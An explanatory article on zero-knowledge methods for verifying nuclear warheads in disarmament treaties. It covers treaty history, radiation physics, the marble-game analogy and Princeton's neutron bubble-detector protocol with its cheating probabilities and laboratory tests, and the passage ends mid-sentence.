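# Zero-Knowledge Verification of Nuclear Warheads

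## Why warheads must be confirmed without being seen inside

Zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads is a family of proposed inspection methods for disarmament treaties. These methods would let a state show foreign inspectors that an object is a real nuclear warhead without revealing anything else about it. Physicists at Princeton University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have developed the leading proposals and tested them on stand-in objects in the laboratory. No treaty yet requires such verification.

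An inspection involves a host and an inspector. The host is the state that owns the object and wants to keep its design secret. The inspector, which could be a rival state or an international team, is the party that needs convincing. The object is a treaty accountable item, which means the host has declared it to be a warhead or part of one.

Suppose the host has agreed to take apart 100 warheads. It could fill 100 sealed containers with scrap metal, let the inspector watch technicians destroy the contents, and keep the real weapons in a bunker. Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026) describe this danger in *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*. Opening the containers would expose the fraud, but if one held a real warhead, the inspector would learn how the host builds its weapons. The inspector must therefore gain high confidence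 in an item while learning nothing about it, which *A Zero Knowledge Protocol For Nuclear Warhead Verification*, a technical report from Princeton, calls a paradox.

### What past treaties counted

The United States and Russia have so far avoided the problem by counting missiles and bombers. Silos, submarines and bomber bases are large and easy to tell apart, and negotiators assumed that the number of delivery vehicles was a fair measure of how many weapons a state could use. Taranto (2016), in *Nuclear Science*, reports that Alexander Glaser, one of the Princeton researchers, thinks past talks did not cover warheads partly because checking them might expose classified information.

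The counting rules became more precise over time. START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile and bomber. Its successor New START, signed in 2010, counted the actual number of re-entry vehicles on each missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. A re-entry vehicle is the shell that protects a single warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. Each deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*.

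These rules never required anyone to confirm that a re-entry vehicle held a working warhead. This hardly mattered under a ceiling, because a host that mounted an empty shell on a missile only used up part of its own allowance. A dismantlement treaty reverses the incentive, since the host keeps a real weapon for every dummy the inspector accepts.

New START also did not limit strategic warheads in storage, shorter-range tactical weapons, or retired warheads awaiting disassembly, according to Kowitt, Moore and colleagues in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (2026). They put the combined American and Russian total in the last data exchanges at 2,893 deployed warheads. Fichtlscherer and colleagues estimate that nine countries held roughly 12,100 warheads at the beginning of 2025, and Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New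 Nuclear Arms* (2026) puts the American and Russian share at about 86 percent. On those figures, which come from different dates, the treaty counted a little more than a quarter of the two countries' warheads. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) also notes that past treaties left non-strategic warheads entirely outside formal verification.

New START's legal ceilings ended when the treaty expired in February 2026. The treaty had allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, but the COVID-19 pandemic halted them in 2020 and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted them further, which left the United States and Russia relying largely on their own intelligence. A replacement does not look close. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised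 a dialogue on nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026 but gave no time frame, and their statement did not mention negotiations on a three-way reduction treaty, which China has consistently rejected. The declaration included no specific arms reductions, according to Lotz's *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (2026).

The case for inspecting individual warheads therefore concerns future treaties. *Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Yan and Glaser, 2015) argues that as arsenals shrink, negotiators may want to limit the total number of weapons, including those in storage. Inspectors can't count stored warheads by counting missiles or bombers, so they would have to inspect the warheads themselves.

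### Why the design stays secret

The United States has declassified the fact that every American weapon core containing plutonium has at least 500 grams of it, and that 4 kilograms would hypothetically be enough for one explosive device. The masses, shapes and material compositions of particular weapons remain secret, and hosts give several reasons for this.

Revealing a warhead's design could weaken deterrence and aid proliferation. Kowitt and colleagues argue that an adversary who can model a state's weapons more precisely may undermine that state's confidence in its own arsenal. Details such as the ratio of explosive yield to mass, or the techniques for making a warhead small, could also help another state or a terrorist group develop a better weapon sooner.

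There is also a legal reason for keeping warhead designs secret. Under Article I of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), nuclear-weapon states may not help any non-nuclear-weapon state make nuclear weapons, and under Article II non-nuclear-weapon states may not seek or receive such help. Fichtlscherer and colleagues note the widespread argument that these articles prohibit disclosing warhead designs. The argument is strongest when inspectors come from non-nuclear-weapon states. Between the United States and Russia, which both already have nuclear weapons, the case for secrecy has to depend more on the concern about deterrence.

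### The physics an inspection relies on

Isotopes are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically almost identical, but a weapon core needs uranium that is mostly uranium-235, or plutonium that is mostly plutonium-239. Depleted uranium, which is nearly all uranium-238, has almost the same density and appearance as the weapon material. If a host used it to imitate a warhead, the fake would be an isotopic hoax. A fake with the wrong shape is a geometric hoax.

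Many of these isotopes emit gamma rays, which are high-energy photons, at characteristic energies. Uranium-235 has a strong line at 186 kiloelectronvolts (keV, a unit of energy) and plutonium-239 has one at 414 keV. A detector with good energy resolution can therefore identify the isotope that emitted the radiation.

Matter weakens radiation on its way out. If a narrow beam of intensity I₀ enters a layer of thickness x, the part that crosses without interacting is

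I = I₀ · e^(−μx)

where the attenuation coefficient μ depends on the material and on the energy of the radiation. The inverse of μ is the mean free path, the average distance a particle travels before it interacts. For 186-keV gamma rays in uranium this is only 0.36 millimetres, so one millimetre of uranium lets through about 6 percent of them. In air the same rays travel some 65 metres on average.

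Neutrons follow the same exponential law, with different coefficients. Gamma rays mostly interact with electrons, so two isotopes of the same element are generally hard to distinguish with a gamma beam. Neutrons interact with nuclei. Many heavy isotopes absorb neutrons strongly at particular energies, called resonances, and their pattern differs between isotopes. Fast neutrons also pass through thicknesses of heavy metal that would stop low-energy gamma rays.

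When a beam crosses several layers, the products μx add up in the exponent. A single transmission measurement determines only this sum, so a thin layer of uranium can give the same reading as a thick layer of steel. Measurements along many lines through the object, however, build up a picture of its interior. That picture would help the inspector a great deal, but the host cannot allow the inspector to see it.

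Radiation arrives at random. If a detector registers N counts on average, repeated measurements have a standard deviation of about √N. With 10,000 counts, that is 100 counts, or 1 percent. To reduce it to 0.1 percent, the inspector needs a million counts. *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) reports 393.2 counts per second over about 24 minutes, or some 566,000 counts in all. The square root of that total is about 750 counts, and dividing by the 1,440 seconds gives the paper's reported uncertainty of 0.5 counts per second.

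Because of this scatter, any pass-or-fail test will sometimes err by chance. A reading lands more than three standard deviations above its expected value in 0.13 percent of cases, and more than five above in about one case in three million. Counting for longer reduces random error, but not other errors, such as those caused by a background that varies from place to place.

### What a detector saw on the *Slava*

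The measurement by Fetter and colleagues is a rare public example of what such an instrument records next to a real weapon. On 5 July 1989, scientists from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and from the Soviet Academy of Sciences boarded the cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea near Yalta. Their hosts said the ship carried one nuclear-armed cruise missile, in a starboard launch tube. The Americans placed a portable germanium detector on the tube, about 73 centimetres from the centre of the missile.

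The count rate on the tube holding the warhead was more than ten times the 36.3 counts per second on the empty tube next to it. The spectrum contained lines of both uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Another Soviet team detected the warhead with neutron counters aboard a helicopter (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2009, *The Black Sea Experiment*).

Fetter and colleagues then tried to work out the design from their data. They built computer models of a warhead with layers of plutonium, uranium, explosive and steel, and adjusted the layers until the predicted gamma lines matched the observed ones. Many combinations fitted, because a change in one quantity could offset a change in another. The plutonium could weigh anything from 3 to 6 kilograms and have an outer radius of 5.4 to 8.0 centimetres, and the explosive could be 3 to 10 centimetres thick. The team concluded that passive detectors cannot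 reveal sensitive design information, at least when inspectors measure from a few positions and for less than an hour.

A cautious host might find the same results more worrying. The 24-minute measurement with a portable instrument ruled out one type of design, in which a uranium shell directly surrounds the plutonium. The team could also estimate that about 4 percent of the plutonium was plutonium-240. Traces of uranium-232, an isotope that forms in reactors and does not occur in nature, showed that the Soviet Union had enriched uranium recovered from used reactor fuel. Fichtlscherer and colleagues judge that the publications from this experiment probably still contain the most precise public knowledge of how a real nuclear weapon is built.

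The experiment also has a weakness for inspectors under a dismantlement treaty. It tested whether a ship was hiding a nuclear missile, and the lines of uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are strong evidence of that. But a host trying to pass off a fake warhead wants the detector to find plutonium. The spectrum's ambiguity protected the Soviet design, but if warheads with 3 and with 6 kilograms of plutonium can produce the same spectrum within the errors, an object that is not a warhead might produce it too.

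More intrusive measurements reduce the ambiguity but expose more of the design. Fetter, Frolov and colleagues observe in *Detecting Nuclear Warheads* (1990) that high-energy X-rays can show the dense core of any type of nuclear warhead inside a missile canister. An inspector with such an image could reject many fakes, but no host would hand it over.

### Attributes and templates

Weapon laboratories have developed two ways to judge from measurements whether an item is a genuine warhead. In attribute verification, the inspector checks whether the item has general properties that the parties agree every warhead should have. In template verification, the inspector compares the item's radiation signature with that of a reference item that both sides accept as genuine. The raw data are secret in both methods, so the laboratories' designs use an information barrier, equipment that shows the inspector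 only an agreed result, such as a green or red light.

Three kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium cast as a plain bar can pass an attribute test but fail a template comparison. The AVNG attribute system, which Russian scientists built with American support and demonstrated at Sarov in 2009, tested for the presence of plutonium, a plutonium mass above 2 kilograms, and a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1. The bar would pass all three tests, although nobody could detonate it as a weapon. The bar would fail a template comparison that used a shape-sensitive measurement, because its signature would differ from the reference warhead's.

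Adding attributes helps up to a point. *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* (Yan and Glaser) lists American and Chinese systems that also test for symmetry, which would probably catch the bar, but a hollow plutonium sphere of the wrong size might still pass. Thresholds are also hard to set. If some genuine weapon contains only 1.5 kilograms of plutonium, a 2-kilogram threshold rejects it, while a lower threshold makes a fake cheaper to build. A threshold set exactly at the smallest plutonium mass in the arsenal would reveal a design detail. Even with an agreed threshold, mass is hard to measure through unknown layers, so *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes* (Göttsche and Kirchner, 2017) assesses each technique by how well it characterises an item whose configuration the inspector does not fully know.

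A template needs no published threshold, since nobody has to state the right value. It can also be very discriminating. In a blind experiment, a system from Oak Ridge National Laboratory correctly told apart 16 types of weapons and components. But a match shows only that two objects are alike in what the instrument measures. If the reference is a fake, every identical fake will pass, so the inspector needs separate grounds for believing the reference is genuine. Unlike attribute systems, conventional template systems also have to store the secret signature between inspections.

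Yan and Glaser report a broad consensus that templates suit a treaty under which inspectors check many items of the same type, and attributes suit a mixed collection. Most specialists also consider templates harder to cheat. The Princeton and MIT methods use templates, and their designers try to compare items with a template without giving the inspector a readable signature.

### Authentication and dismantlement

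Authentication establishes only what an object is at the time of the measurement. A host could present a genuine warhead, pass the test, and then swap the warhead for a dummy on the way to the disassembly hall. To rule this out, the inspector needs a chain of custody, an unbroken record backed by seals, cameras and other physical controls, which shows that the item entering the hall is the one that passed. Custody without authentication is also insufficient, because an inspector could track a fake without a lapse from the storage bunker to its destruction.

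The inspector may also want to test parts removed from the warhead, such as the pit, which is the fissile core of the weapon's first stage. Once the host has melted or chemically converted the metal, the inspector can no longer determine its shape or, often, its origin. This problem arose in the 1990s, when the United States and Russia were developing attribute measurements to confirm that plutonium bound for the Mayak storage facility in Russia came from weapons. Russia eventually decided to store only plutonium it had already converted into unclassified forms. The two countries never used the measurements on warhead components there, and Yan and Glaser note that it is no longer possible to verify whether the material came from warheads.

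## Zero-knowledge proof, and what it means for a physical object

In a template comparison, the host wants the inspector to learn whether two objects match and nothing else. Cryptographers have studied this kind of problem since the 1980s, when Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the zero-knowledge proof for digital data.

An ordinary proof usually reveals more than the fact it proves. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) gives the example of proving that a certain number is not prime. The natural proof is to write down the number's factors, but this also reveals the factors to the reader. A zero-knowledge proof replaces the written argument with an exchange in which a prover makes a claim, a verifier issues random challenges, and the prover's answers convince her step by step. In a warhead inspection, the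 host is the prover and the inspector is the verifier.

### Completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge

A proof is complete if the verifier accepts a true claim with high probability when both parties follow the rules. It is sound if she has at most a small, stated probability of accepting a false claim, whatever the prover tries. It is zero-knowledge if she learns nothing from the exchange except that the claim is true.

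Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) explain in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* that each guarantee protects a party only if that party follows the protocol. An inspector who skips a step may accept a false claim, and a host that breaks the rules may reveal its secret.

Cryptographers define "learns nothing" precisely with a simulation argument. Suppose the inspector keeps a record of everything she saw. If she could have produced an equally likely record without the host, then she cannot have learned the secret from the real one. *Zero Knowledge Proofs*, an illustrated primer, explains that any method for extracting the secret from a real record would work just as well on a simulated one, which was made without knowledge of the secret.

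*Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) describes an example from arithmetic in which the prover claims to know the prime factors of a large number N. Both parties calculate modulo N, keeping only the remainder after dividing by N. Square roots modulo N are easy to compute for someone who knows the factors and very hard for anyone else.

1. The verifier picks a number W and sends its square, X.
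2. The prover picks a random number R and sends R² and XR².
3. The verifier picks one of the two and asks for its square root.
4. The prover answers with R or with R√X.

A prover who doesn't know the factors can prepare for only one of the two questions, so each round has a one-in-two chance of exposing a bluff. The record of the exchange doesn't help the verifier find the factors, because she could have written it all herself. She already knows W, a square root of X, so she can pick her own R and work out both numbers and either answer.

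For the same reason, the record proves nothing to anyone else, since a third person can't tell a real exchange from an invented one. Marleau and colleagues, most of them at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, consider this poorly suited to arms control because other countries may want evidence that the host and the inspector didn't agree to fake the result.

### Two cups of marbles

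The Princeton researchers explain their scheme with a game of marbles in their 2014 *Nature* paper, which Portside's *A New Way to Verify Nuclear Weapons, With Math* quotes. The host has two cups and wants to prove to an inspector that they hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. Say each cup holds 37. The host secretly puts 63 marbles into each of two buckets. The inspector then chooses which cup the host pours into which bucket, and she counts 100 marbles in each.

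Cups with equal numbers of marbles always pass, so the game is complete. It is also zero-knowledge, because an honest host produces two totals of 100 whether each cup held 37 marbles or 80, and the inspector could have predicted both totals before she arrived.

Suppose that one cup holds only 35. The host can put 63 marbles in one bucket and 65 in the other, and hope that the inspector pairs the cup of 37 with the bucket of 63. If she does, both totals are 100 and the cheat succeeds, but the other pairing gives 102 and 98. No way of filling the buckets gives 100 under both pairings, because each bucket would have to hold 63 marbles to complete one cup and 65 to complete the other.

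A cheating host therefore has at most a 1/2 chance of passing a single round. Over five rounds, with new buckets and a new random choice each time, its chance falls to at most (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. The host must be unable to predict the inspector's choices, because if it knew them in advance, it could arrange the buckets to pass every round.

A host that fails the test also reveals information. From totals of 102 and 98, the inspector can infer that the cups probably differ by two marbles, but not that one holds 37. A cruder cheat can reveal the number itself. If the host leaves 63 marbles in both buckets and substitutes an empty cup for one of the full ones, the inspector counts 63 in one bucket and subtracts from 100 to get 37. John Finney of University College London told Physics World, in *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* (2014), that this property works against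 attempts to cheat.

The deterrent works only if the buckets hold a real secret. A host that brings only worthless objects, and fills the buckets to match them, risks exposing only a worthless design. But an honest host that miscounts its marbles can accidentally reveal a real secret.

### Hiding the number with chance

With a fixed total of 100, the host must know exactly how many marbles its cups hold. Glaser and colleagues' 2012 version of the game does not have this requirement. For each of ten pairs of buckets, the host picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in each bucket. The inspector opens nine pairs and checks that the two buckets in each pair hold the same number. The host then pours one cup into each bucket of the tenth pair, and the inspector checks only that the two totals match.

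This version hides the number very well but not perfectly. Suppose a cup can hold up to 100 marbles and the random number lies between 0 and 999. A cup of 37 then gives a total from 37 to 1,036. The inspector learns nothing from most totals, but a total of 1,036 would mean the cup held at least 37 marbles, and a total of 20 would mean a cup held at most 20.

*Physical Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Physical Properties* (Fisch, Freund and Naor, 2014) gives an upper limit on the leak for a similar game with two pairs of buckets. If cups hold up to n marbles and the random number is drawn from N possible values, a real record and a simulated one differ in probability by at most n/N. That limit is 10 percent in the example, and a range of a million values would cut it to 0.01 percent.

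They also found a way to remove the leak. For each pair of buckets holding r marbles, the host prepares a second pair holding r + 1,000 and uses whichever pair brings the total to between 1,000 and 1,999. With 37 marbles in the cup and r = 200, the first pair would give 237, so the host uses the second and the inspector counts 1,237. Every total in the range is now equally likely, whatever the cups hold.

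### From numbers to things

Both parties can write a number down and agree on it. An inspector knows a sealed object only through measurements, and these scatter. Philippe, Barak and Glaser therefore define zero-knowledge for objects in terms of probabilities. The host wants to prove that an object has some property, for instance that it contains a sphere of plutonium, while hiding details such as the sphere's radius. Let X and X′ stand for any two objects with the property, and Y for what the inspector observes. The proof is perfectly zero-knowledge if

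P(Y | X) = P(Y | X′)

so that every object with the property produces the same spread of results. Objects made from the same blueprint still differ slightly, so the authors add a looser version, statistical zero-knowledge, in which the two distributions only have to be too close to tell apart.

An information barrier can also meet this definition, as Philippe and colleagues point out, but both sides have to trust a box that has measured the secret. In the marble game, nobody measures the secret in front of the inspector.

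Radiation counts can replace the marbles if the random variation in the totals matches as well as the average. Suppose a genuine warhead lets through enough radiation for 3,700 counts on average, and the host has given the detector a preload, an earlier exposure, averaging 6,300. The total averages 10,000, with a standard deviation of 100. Any other split that adds up to 10,000 gives the same average and standard deviation. The inspector could generate such numbers on a computer at home, and *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) concludes on these grounds that she learns nothing. If the host could preload exactly 6,300 counts every time, the standard deviation of the total would be only √3,700, about 61. After enough repetitions, the inspector could calculate the secret 3,700 from the standard deviation.

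Fisch and colleagues extend the simulation argument to physical objects by comparing the real inspection with an ideal one, in which a trusted third party measures the object privately and tells the inspector only yes or no. A real protocol is zero-knowledge if a simulator given only this answer can imitate everything a dishonest inspector would see, so well that no outside observer could tell the difference.

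Another difference is that the prover in the factoring example has knowledge the verifier lacks, while a warhead's host has control over access. Anyone allowed to put a detector against the bare warhead could measure it. An inspector could also break open the container, which the definition treats as open cheating. The host would notice, but the definition doesn't protect the secret afterwards.

Even then, the guarantee covers only the physical operations that the designers have listed. Fisch and colleagues give the example of litmus paper, which can show that a solution is acidic without showing how acidic. The prover has to destroy the paper afterwards, because the verifier could analyse the traces of solution left on it. Detectors raise the same concern. Alexander Glaser told Physics World that his group, which planned to use detectors that record neutrons as bubbles, had to find out whether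 anyone could distinguish a fresh bubble from a preloaded one. If so, the inspector could subtract the preload and recover the secret. Fisch and colleagues acknowledge that mathematics cannot prove the list of operations complete, so its completeness is an assumption about physics.

### What noise does to soundness

A wrong marble total always exposes the host, but chance variation in a radiation measurement can hide a real difference or create an apparent one. The miss rate β is the probability that a false item passes a given measurement, and the false alarm rate α is the probability that a genuine item fails one.

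Philippe and colleagues' 2016 paper works out what this does to a cheating host's chances. The host presents n objects, one of them the reference, along with n preloads, and the inspector assigns the preloads at random. The host's best plan is to make all the other objects identical fakes and to prepare matching preloads for them. It then escapes a round with probability of at most

1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

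The first term is the chance that the genuine preload goes to the genuine reference. The second is the chance that it doesn't and noise hides the mismatch. With two objects and no noise, the formula gives 1/2, as in the marble game. With two objects and β = 0.1, it gives 0.55, which raises the chance of escape over five independent rounds from about 3 percent to about 5 percent. With ten objects and the same β, the chance of escape in a single round is 0.19.

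Repetition also makes an honest host more likely to fail. If a genuine set of objects fails 5 percent of rounds by chance, it passes five in a row only 77 percent of the time. The parties would therefore need a rule that allows an occasional bad result, and each extra measurement takes time and money. The formula also assumes that every fake differs visibly from the reference in at least one orientation and at one neutron energy. Only physical analysis can justify this assumption, and a skilled forger would try to build a fake that violates it.

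The parties must also agree on how much two genuine warheads may differ. In Fisch and colleagues' protocol, the inspector can accept counts that don't match exactly, but she then sees the difference between them and so learns about small, harmless variations between the warheads.

### When both cups are wrong

Suppose a genuine warhead corresponds to 37 marbles, but the host brings two cups of 35 and puts 65 in each bucket. The inspector will count 100 in each bucket whichever cup she pours into it. More rounds would give the same result, because repetition only protects her against accepting unequal cups as equal. The protocol correctly proves that the two cups are equal, but the inspector needs to know whether they match a genuine warhead.

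In the extreme case Marleau and colleagues describe, every item the host has ever declared could match every other item and an empty container. In the marble game, the host would bring two empty cups and put 100 marbles in each bucket.

A match therefore makes the inspector only as confident in the item as she is in the reference. If she is 80 percent sure that the reference is genuine, she can be only 80 percent sure of the item, even after a flawless comparison. Glaser stated the requirement in Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013): "You just need to know that one warhead is good". Marleau and colleagues consider this the hard part and object that the protocol moves the problem of authentication elsewhere.

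In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could show directly that an object is a warhead, without the reference. The formal definitions allow any physical property, but the parties would first have to define a warhead in terms that a measurement can test. Attribute tests attempt this, but some fakes can pass them. *Secure Physical Computation Using Disposable Circuits* also says that Fisch, Freund and Naor's 2014 framework didn't include a general method for proving any physical property. A proof of sameness still limits how a host can cheat. Submitting fakes alongside a genuine reference carries a high risk of exposure, so the host first has to get a fake accepted as the reference.

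## Princeton's neutron radiography protocol and its test

The Princeton protocol applies the marble game to neutrons. Neutrons that pass through a warhead replace the marbles in the cup, and detectors that the host has secretly exposed beforehand replace the buckets. As in the game, a good result shows only that the items are alike, so Philippe and colleagues require at least one reference warhead that the inspector already believes to be genuine, such as one she chooses from a missile or bomber in active service.

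Glaser and colleagues' first design, from 2012, relied on a hypothetical detector that would start from a random setting and keep only three binary digits of the neutron count, rolling over from 7 to 0 like an odometer. Each reading would look random, and only the difference between two readings would be meaningful. A year later, Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* proposed using an existing detector and a total that both sides would agree on in advance. The 2014 *Nature* paper, *A Zero Knowledge Protocol For Nuclear Warhead Verification*, also relies on differential measurements.

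### Counting neutrons in bubbles

The detector is a glass tube of gel containing tiny droplets of a fluorocarbon that is above its boiling point but has not boiled. A fast neutron can make a droplet vaporise and swell into a bubble about six times as wide. The bubbles stay in the gel, where anyone can photograph and count them. Philippe and colleagues' tubes held about 4,000 droplets per cubic centimetre, each a tenth of a millimetre across. At 21 °C they responded only to neutrons above 1 megaelectronvolt (MeV, or 1,000 keV) and not to gamma rays.

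Bubbles accumulate in a tube over successive exposures, so the host can produce some of them in advance and the warhead can produce the rest during the inspection. Ten minutes at about 34 atmospheres turns the bubbles back into droplets, so the tube can be reused.

The tube also contains no electronics, because a chip could conceal a circuit that passes fakes or leaks the design to the inspector. The neutron source and the equipment for reading the tubes do need electronics, but they never hold the secret. The inspector may study them at length, according to a Princeton paper in *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), the proceedings of a workshop that the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management co-sponsored.

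A generator produces the beam of 14 MeV neutrons by fusing deuterium and tritium, two heavy isotopes of hydrogen. An array of tubes behind the warhead, 367 of them in the group's computer model, records its shadow as bubbles, with fewer where the neutrons crossed more metal. More tubes off to the side would count neutrons that scatter or come from fission, because the shadow alone hardly distinguishes isotopes of the same element.

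### An inspection step by step

The two sides first agree on a number, N_max, which is the count that a tube would reach with nothing in the beam. A warhead always blocks some neutrons, and the preload makes up the shortfall:

N_pre + N_exp = N_max

where N_exp is the count expected behind a genuine item. Philippe and colleagues set out the rest of the procedure as follows.

1. The host makes a batch of tubes and measures how each responds to neutrons. The inspector chooses some of them for the inspection and can take others home to check the host's calibration.
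2. The host radiographs its own warheads at many angles and several beam energies. It leaves the reference out of this work, so that nobody has to interrupt the reference's chain of custody.
3. With the inspector absent, the host preloads one set of tubes per item for each combination of angle and energy.
4. The inspector names an angle and an energy, and the host brings out the matching sets under opaque covers.
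5. The inspector decides at random which set goes with the reference and which with each of the other items.
6. The host exposes the items to the beam. Each side monitors the neutron output with its own instrument, so that both know the dose was right.
7. Both sides count the bubbles and apply a statistical test that they agreed in advance.
8. The inspector picks some of the used tubes. The parties recompress them and expose them again to confirm that they work as specified.

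The inspector can repeat steps 4 to 8 at the same angle and energy or at new ones. Glaser and colleagues suggest placing the warhead inside a spherical container, so that she can ask for any rotation without learning which way the warhead faced at the start. They also think she may not need to measure the reference every time, because the possibility that she will use a given tube on the reference may deter the host from preparing that tube for a fake.

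The inspector does all this in public view and gets only the bubble counts. For instance, she is not allowed to test the tubes for radioactivity induced by the beam.

The greatest danger to an honest host is making a mistake. If a technician puts the preloaded tubes in the wrong order, the final counts form a pattern that carries information about the warhead. *A Zero Knowledge Protocol For Nuclear Warhead Verification* proposes that the parties photograph the used tubes on film and leave the film undeveloped. The host then examines the tubes in private and releases them only if the counts are flat. The inspector can compare the released tubes with the film, so the host cannot alter them undetected in the meantime.

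### Why a matching total carries no signal

The host arranges for a genuine item to produce an average count of N_max at every position. The scatter around that average must also be the same everywhere, which follows from how the bubbles form.

A neutron crossing one of Philippe and colleagues' tubes had only about a 4-in-10,000 chance of making a bubble, so 120 bubbles meant some 300,000 neutrons. When many particles each have a small, independent chance of leaving a mark, the number of marks follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Suppose the preload averages a bubbles and the warhead's contribution averages b. The probability of a total of k is the sum over all the ways of splitting k between the two:

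P(k) = Σⱼ [e^(−a) aʲ / j!] · [e^(−b) b^(k−j) / (k−j)!] = e^(−(a+b)) (a+b)ᵏ / k!

The second equality follows from the binomial theorem. The result depends only on the sum a + b, which is N_max, so tubes behind thick and thin metal have the same average and the same scatter. The host gets the right scatter in the preload simply by exposing the tubes to a neutron source.

The result depends on the tubes behaving the same way during the preload and the inspection. Temperature affects both their sensitivity and their energy threshold, so the host has to keep the temperature steady. The preloaded bubbles also must not age visibly before the inspection.

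### The odds for a cheating host

A cheating host's chance of escaping detection in a round is at most 1/n + β(1 − 1/n). This bound comes from counting the ways to pair tubes with items. Suppose the host presents n items, of which s are identical fakes and the rest, including the reference, are genuine. It prepares n sets of tubes and makes p of them to suit the fakes.

If p and s differ, at least one item must end up with the wrong set. The host then escapes only if noise hides the mismatch, which happens with probability of at most β. If p equals s, the inspector's random choice might happen to give every fake a set made for it. There are C(n,s) ways to choose s items out of n, and only one of them suits the host, so

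P(escape) ≤ 1/C(n,s) + β(1 − 1/C(n,s))

The host wants C(n,s) to be small. With ten items and β = 0.1, five fakes give 252 possible choices and an escape probability of about 0.10. One fake or nine fakes give only ten choices and a probability of 0.19. Nine fakes carry no more risk than one and let the host keep nine warheads, so it would choose nine. In general, the host does best with n − 1 fakes, and since C(n,n−1) = n, this gives the bound. The calculation considers at most n − 1 fakes because the reference is assumed to be genuine.

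Philippe and colleagues think that a 0.19 chance of escaping detection may be low enough to deter a host. Five independent rounds would reduce it to about 1 in 4,000, but only if every round uses an angle and energy at which the fake looks different. The formula assumes only that one such combination exists, and β applies only to that combination. If just one of 20 available combinations exposes the fake and the inspector picks at random, the host escapes a round about 96 percent of the time, ignoring false alarms. Working through all 20 would be better, but she would need 20 rounds to reach the 0.19 that the formula gives for one.

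The derivation also assumes that the host preloads each set of tubes for either the reference or the fake. A host could instead choose preloads halfway between the two. If the fake lets through enough extra neutrons to produce 100 more bubbles at some position, the reference ends up 50 bubbles short and the fake 50 over, whichever set of tubes the inspector pairs with each. At an N_max of about 1,200, the standard deviation is 35, so neither total would stand out. Repeating the measurement exposes the cheating, because over ten exposures the discrepancy grows to 500 bubbles while the standard deviation grows only to about 110.

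For repetition to help at all, a cheat must pass a round less often than an honest host does. Writing α for the false alarm rate, this means

1/n + β(1 − 1/n) < 1 − α

With two items and α = 0.05, any β below 0.9 satisfies the condition. Even a weak measurement is therefore enough in principle, though a β near 0.9 would require very many rounds.

### Simulations with a tungsten ball

Before building the apparatus, the group simulated inspections with MCNP, a program that follows individual neutrons through matter by random sampling. The British Test Object, a ball 18.9 centimetres across made of nested polystyrene, tungsten, aluminium, graphite and steel shells, stood in for the warhead. It contains 7.75 kilograms of tungsten and no nuclear material, and weapon scientists use it to calibrate imaging systems.

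In the 2013 simulation, Glaser and colleagues replaced all the tungsten with lead of the same dimensions and set N_max at 1,000. The lead let more neutrons through, so the counts rose. The group compared several statistical tests, each adjusted to reject 5 percent of genuine items. The most effective test averaged the squared deviations from N_max, and with 60 to 65 tubes it missed the fake less than 1 percent of the time. Other tests needed up to 150 tubes. The calculation left out neutrons that bounce back from the walls of the room, which a real inspection would have to control.

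A host might hold back only a small part of a warhead's heavy metal, since an inspector could easily spot the replacement of all of it with lead. The 2014 simulations modeled the removal of 543 grams of tungsten, a 36-degree segment of the outer ring that made up 7 percent of the total. They also repeated the lead swap, with N_max at 5,000 and tubes sensitive only above 10 MeV. The *Nature* paper concludes that the method can distinguish genuine from altered items very well.

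Detecting a small change takes far more bubbles than detecting a large one. In its INMM proceedings paper, the group estimates that an N_max of 1,000 can be enough to expose a large removal or substitution, but that the inspector may need a count of 32,000 for a 95 percent chance of detecting that lead has replaced 7 percent of the tungsten. Random scatter is about 3 percent of the count in the first case and about 0.6 percent in the second. The group calls these figures conservative because they leave out the side detectors, though it was still developing those.

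### Aluminium and steel cubes

*Experimental Demonstration of a Physical Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Goldston and colleagues, 2015) gave the first account of a laboratory test, and Philippe and colleagues published the full results in 2016. The researchers built the reference and the fakes from 5-centimetre cubes of aluminium and steel, arranged in patterns under an aluminium hood. By the exponential attenuation law, about 31 percent of the 14-MeV neutrons pass through a steel cube without interacting, and about 53 percent pass through an aluminium cube. A single row of seven tubes stood behind the cubes, about 110 centimetres from the generator.

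The tubes could hold many more bubbles than a camera could count, because bubbles overlap in photographs. The team therefore stopped each exposure at about 120 bubbles, after around four minutes, and used a mathematical model to correct for the hidden ones. Ten exposures combined gave an effective N_max of 1,191.

For each item the team calculated

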